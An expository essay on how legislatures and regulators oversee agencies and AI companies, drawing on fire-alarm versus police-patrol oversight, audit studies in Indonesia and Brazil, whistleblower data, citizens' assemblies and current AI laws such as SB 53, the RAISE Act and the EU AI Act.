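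Legislatures usually leave the details to an agency. The US Affordable Care Act ran to more than 2,400 pages, yet the Department of Health and Human Services decided that women could get contraception without paying, as Magazinnik notes in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of lectures at MIT. The agency then needs experts, and industry can usually pay them more. Magazinnik describes a model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty in which officials make the effort to become experts only if they can use their expertise to shape policy, and those who do are the ones with strong views about policy. A legislature that wants an expert AI regulator may therefore have to give it real discretion and accept that its staff won't be neutral. The legislature then has to oversee the regulator too.

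### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguish two ways for the US Congress to oversee agencies. In a police patrol, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. With a fire alarm, it relies on citizens and interest groups to find problems and complain, and gives them the means to do so, such as access to information or the right to challenge a decision in court.

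McCubbins and Schwartz argue that legislators sensibly prefer to wait for other people to raise an alarm rather than carry out routine inspections. Other people then do most of the monitoring, and legislators spend their time on problems that somebody cares about and will thank them for solving. A Congress that carries out few routine inspections may therefore be overseeing agencies well.

Suppose a committee has enough staff to investigate five AI companies a year out of 100, and four of the 100 have a serious problem. If it chooses five at random, it finds one problem every five years on average. Suppose instead that outsiders complain each year about two of the four companies with a problem and three of the others. If the committee investigates those five, it finds two problems a year, ten times as many for the same work. A complaint is a cue that raises the chance of finding a problem,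 here from 4% to 40%, so an investigation is more likely to be worth the staff time.

Responding to a problem can also have a lasting effect. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, found that agencies were 18.5% less likely to repeat an infraction if Congress had held a hearing on it. But Congress chooses which infractions get hearings, so it may pick ones that agencies would have corrected anyway.

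The argument for alarms assumes that legislators want to claim credit and avoid blame, so it shows that alarms are a good use of a legislator's time, not that alarms protect the public. A later paper, *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994), drops the assumption that oversight works. It derives conditions under which delegating to officials makes government more effective, and others under which it amounts to giving up control.

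### When an alarm is informative

Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, review several ways in which alarms can mislead. One is that people complain about only some kinds of mistake. Students tell a professor when a teaching assistant has marked them too low, but not when the mark is too high. Similarly, people whom an AI system wrongly refuses a loan may complain, while people who wrongly receive one probably won't. A bank that judged the system by complaints alone would make it approve too many loans.

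Another danger is false complaints. If outsiders complained about two of the four companies with a problem and 48 of the other 96, only 4% of complaints would be justified. The committee would then do no better by investigating complaints than by choosing companies at random.

Some groups warn of a problem whatever the facts. Cameron and Gordon give the example of civil engineers, who gain from public works and always give the country's roads and bridges a failing grade. Voters learn little from this report unless somebody can verify it, though silence from the engineers would suggest that the roads and bridges are in good condition. A firm that sells AI monitoring has a similar interest in reporting that other companies' systems are unsafe.

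Rivals can be more informative. A politician's challenger gains from exposing any mistake the incumbent makes, on any side of any issue, and says nothing when the incumbent was right. In Cameron and Gordon's model, voters can learn a great deal from such a challenger if they can check the evidence with almost no effort. Without such evidence, the incumbent can dismiss the accusation as fake. An AI company has a strong reason to look for faults in a competitor's product, and a regulator who can reproduce a fault in a few minutes doesn't need to trust the company's motives. Regulators can often do this with a public chatbot, but not with a model that only its developer can use.

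### Harms that nobody reports in time

A lack of complaints is reassuring only if somebody could have noticed a problem, and outsiders rarely notice some of the harms that AI systems may cause. An applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejects seldom learns why, so she doesn't know she has anything to complain about. Customers also can't report a dangerous ability that a company has found in an unreleased model.

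Even people who notice a harm may not find it worth reporting. If a billing system overcharges a million customers by $2 each, they lose $2 million in total. But each would spend more than $2 worth of time on a complaint, so it may be rational for all of them not to complain.

A complaint made after an irreversible accident can't undo the loss, but it may prevent the next accident. Much safety law develops this way. When the first accident would be too harmful to accept as a lesson, somebody has to look for the danger beforehand.

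### Audits and village meetings in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared audits with public monitoring in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money, typically about $8,800 per village. Local officials could steal by billing for gravel or labour that never went into the road. To measure the theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated what each road had actually cost to build and compared that with the village's accounts.

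In villages chosen at random, officials learned before construction began that government auditors would certainly come. In the others, the chance of an audit was about 4%. Missing spending averaged 19.2% in the villages that expected an audit and 27.7% in the others. An audit cost about $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might have achieved most of the benefit for less money, although the experiment didn't test this.

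Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found faults in 90% of villages, but these were usually missing receipts or skipped procedures and rarely proved theft. Their main sanction was to read out their findings at an open village meeting. Olken estimates that audits brought missing spending down to about 6% in villages where the head faced an election within two years.

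The auditors examined the accounts and the road, but not who had worked on it. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of the project's head were about 14 percentage points more likely to have a paid job on the road. Olken thinks officials were probably shifting to another way of profiting from the project, though relatives may simply have been more reliable workers. An AI company whose auditors run a fixed list of tests could similarly neglect whatever is not on the list.

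Olken's experiment also tried to involve the villagers. Officials already had to account for their spending at public meetings, which usually drew 30 to 50 people from an adult population of about 2,500. Olken's team distributed hundreds of invitations in some villages, and in others distributed both invitations and anonymous comment forms. Invitations alone raised attendance by about 40%, and villagers who received forms returned an average of 140 per meeting. Yet missing spending hardly changed on average.

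Free-riding seems to explain part of this result. The invitations reduced missing wages, which workers had a personal reason to watch, but not missing materials, which made up most of the potential loss and harmed everyone in the village a little. The comment forms failed for a different reason. Missing spending fell by between 5 and 9 percentage points, depending on the method of estimation, when schools distributed the forms, but it didn't fall when neighbourhood heads did, apparently because the heads gave them to people who already favoured the project.

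The audits may have discouraged villagers from watching. In *Monitoring Corruption*, a reanalysis with the same main title as Olken's paper, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) separate the villages that expected an audit from those that did not. The average shares of missing spending were as follows.

| | No invitations | Invitations, some with comment forms, sent through schools |
|---|---|---|
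| No audit expected | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Audit expected | 19.2% | 20.1% |

Inviting people through schools worked almost as well as an audit in villages that didn't expect one, but made no difference in villages that did. Gonzalez and colleagues also found that people attended fewer meetings and raised fewer problems when they knew auditors were coming. They calculate that monitoring by villagers alone was almost three times as cost-effective as auditing.

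The exact figures are uncertain because these comparisons split the villages into small groups, which the original experiment was not designed for. The result is still plausible, because something similar happens when reviewers know that a colleague will check the same output. If a government introduces official audits of AI companies, journalists and academics might test the companies' systems less.

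### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began drawing lots to decide which municipalities to audit. It holds the draws in public alongside the national lottery, which makes it hard to exempt political allies. A team of 10 to 15 auditors then spends a week or two examining how each selected municipality used federal money. The government pays for the audit, publishes the findings and sends them to prosecutors and the local legislature. By February 2015, auditors had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

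Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that corruption was 8% lower in Brazilian municipalities with a past audit than in those facing their first. Past audits also made later legal action 20% more likely. The 8% is a proportional reduction, much smaller than Olken's 8.5 percentage points, which amounted to nearly a third of the missing money. But the studies measure different things. Every municipality in the Brazilian study knew that the audit lottery might select it, so the 8% excludes any deterrent effect the lottery had on all of them.

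News of audits seems to have reduced corruption in neighbouring municipalities too. In a 2016 draft of the same study, Avis and colleagues estimated that an additional audit in a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5% in places with local media. In their model, 72% of the total reduction comes from fear of legal consequences, and little comes from voters choosing better mayors.

Voters did use audit findings when they received them. Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, compared municipalities where auditors reported before the 2004 elections with those where they reported afterwards. All the mayors were eligible for re-election. When auditors had found two corrupt practices, publishing the report before the vote lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points. When they had found three, it lowered the chance by almost 14 points.

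Local radio increased the reports' effect on elections. In municipalities with one station, a report of two corrupt practices reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by 11 percentage points, while a clean report raised it by 17. Newspapers reached few people in these places, and most voters would have had no reason to look up an audit report, but they could hear its findings on the radio without trying. They learned something useful even though it was still irrational for most of them to study municipal accounts.

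In AI oversight, a journalist or consumer group might play the radio station's role by turning a technical audit into a short comparison of companies. A 200-page report on a government website would meet a legal duty to publish, but few people would read it.

### Who reveals corporate fraud

Auditors and regulators can miss what employees know. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, 7%.

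Employees who report fraud take a considerable risk. Of those whose names became public, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them to resign or significantly changed their duties. When the fraud is against the government, a successful whistleblower can by law receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and for some this reward seems to outweigh the risk. The law matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere.

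The industries differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The study covers only frauds that somebody revealed, so it can't show whether anyone would have found the rest.

Whistleblower rewards that pay a share of the money the government recovers would be difficult to copy for AI when a problem has not yet cost anyone money. Suppose an employee expects to lose $1 million in future earnings by reporting her employer. A 15% share is enough to compensate her if the government recovers at least $6.7 million. But if she reports that her company hid a dangerous test result before releasing a model, there may be no money to recover, and even a $1 million fine would give her only $150,000. A legislature could instead set a fixed reward for evidence that a regulator confirms, though it would then have to decide how much preventing an accident is worth.

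### Paying a few citizens to study

Governments can also inform a small part of the public very well. In a citizens' assembly, people selected largely at random study a question and make recommendations, often for a daily payment. In 2004, British Columbia paid 160 voters C$150 a day to study how the province should elect its legislature. Over most of a year, they heard from experts, held public hearings and debated the options. *When Citizens Decide* (2011), by Patrick Fournier and colleagues, reports from repeated surveys that the members became much better informed about electoral systems.

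People also learn from shorter events. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer factual questions about a subject, spend a weekend discussing it with one another and with experts, and then answer the questions again. Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Roger Jowell reported in 2002 that participants in a British poll on crime knew more afterwards.

An assembly removes both of Downs's reasons for staying ignorant. Members are paid for the time they spend studying, and each member's vote has a real chance of deciding the outcome. If 100 members of a 101-member assembly each vote as if by coin toss, they tie about 8% of the time, leaving the last member to decide. A voter in a national election almost never has that chance. Paying 101 people $150 a day for 20 days would cost about $300,000, or 6 cents per voter in a country with five million voters.

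Voters outside a citizens' assembly don't become informed through it, so they have to treat its recommendation as a cue. In British Columbia's 2005 referendum, 57.7% supported the assembly's proposal, just short of the 60% it needed. Surveys at the time suggested that people who knew about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal, even if they understood little about the proposed voting system. Such trust makes sense only if the organisers chose the assembly's experts fairly. An assembly on AI that heard mainly from AI companies could easily be misled.

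### Who looks under current AI rules

Most existing AI rules rely on alarms, many of which the companies being overseen must raise themselves. The main US state laws, the EU's human oversight rules and one US proposal divide these duties as follows.

| Rule | Who pays | Who looks | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Its own staff | The state's emergency services office |
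| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | Its own staff | A state oversight office |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Presumably the developer | An independent auditor | The developer first |
| EU AI Act's human-oversight duties | The system's supplier and the organisation using it | Staff of the organisation using it | Mostly that organisation |
| Draft SAFE AI Act (US Congress) | Taxpayers, unless companies have to pay a fee | Government evaluators | The government |

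California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both cover developers of the most advanced models. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California gives these developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York will give them 72 hours. Both laws also require large developers to publish the frameworks they use to manage serious risks.

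The state pays little for these reports, but the company decides what its staff look for and is the first to judge whether an event counts as an incident. Fines under SB 53, which are capped at $1 million per violation, may not be large enough to make a company report an embarrassing incident. If hiding an incident lets a company keep $50 million of business, and being caught means losing that business and paying the maximum fine, the chance of being caught has to exceed 98% to deter it.

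Employees are a check on AI developers. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against staff who work on serious risks and report a danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The law makes speaking up less risky, but it doesn't offer the kind of reward that seems to have brought out more whistleblowers in health care. Its protection also excludes many employees who don't work on safety but might still notice a problem.

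Illinois has gone further towards police patrols. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the state's law takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. An auditor can find problems that no outsider has noticed, before they do harm. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest that Gujarat's reform removed. The public will also learn only what the developer or the state publishes.

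The EU's AI Act places its human-oversight duties closer to individual decisions. They apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission expected high-risk systems to make up 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and the organisation using it must assign oversight to people competent to do it. The duties also include the two-person rule for identifying people from biometric data. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in many cases until as late as December 2027.

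The supplier must also enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that this is enough. Over-reliance also depends on workload and training, which are controlled by the organisation using the system, not the supplier. A regulator would also find it hard to prove a breach, because it would often need to know what the right decision had been. Another reason for doubt is that teaching students about automation bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error in Skitka's flight-simulator experiment.

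These duties may produce better decisions without informing anyone outside the organisation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs, from oversight of how a system performs over many cases and whether it meets legal requirements. A radiologist who corrects an AI system's report protects one patient, but a regulator would learn more from the hospital's records of how often its radiologists made such corrections and how often the corrections turned out to be right.

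*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) recommends that organisations using AI agents secure audit rights, independent review and access to the records of each incident. Regulators could also inspect those records after an alarm, much as auditors in Indonesia inspected the accounts.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in the US Congress in early December 2026, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes it as one of three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

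Evaluators inside AI companies could examine models before release instead of waiting for an incident report. In 2026, outside researchers with deep access to OpenAI's internal monitoring reported gaps in it, and the company then widened it.

The public might gain from placing government evaluators in companies, even though this would be more expensive than waiting for complaints. Suppose the government placed ten evaluators in each of eight companies, at $400,000 a year per person. This would cost $32 million a year, or about 10 cents per American. If their work reduced the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by a tenth of a percentage point, it would prevent an average of $100 million in losses a year, about three times its cost. But no single voter or legislator has much to gain from arranging this.

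Permanent evaluators might also become too close to the companies. Olken's auditors visited each village briefly, and he warns that officials might find it easier to bribe auditors whom they meet year after year. Even without bribes, an evaluator inside an AI company could go easy on colleagues she sees every day, or on a firm she hopes will hire her. Olken suggests rotating auditors frequently. With AI, each newcomer would need time to learn how the company's systems work, so rotation would make evaluators more independent but somewhat less expert.
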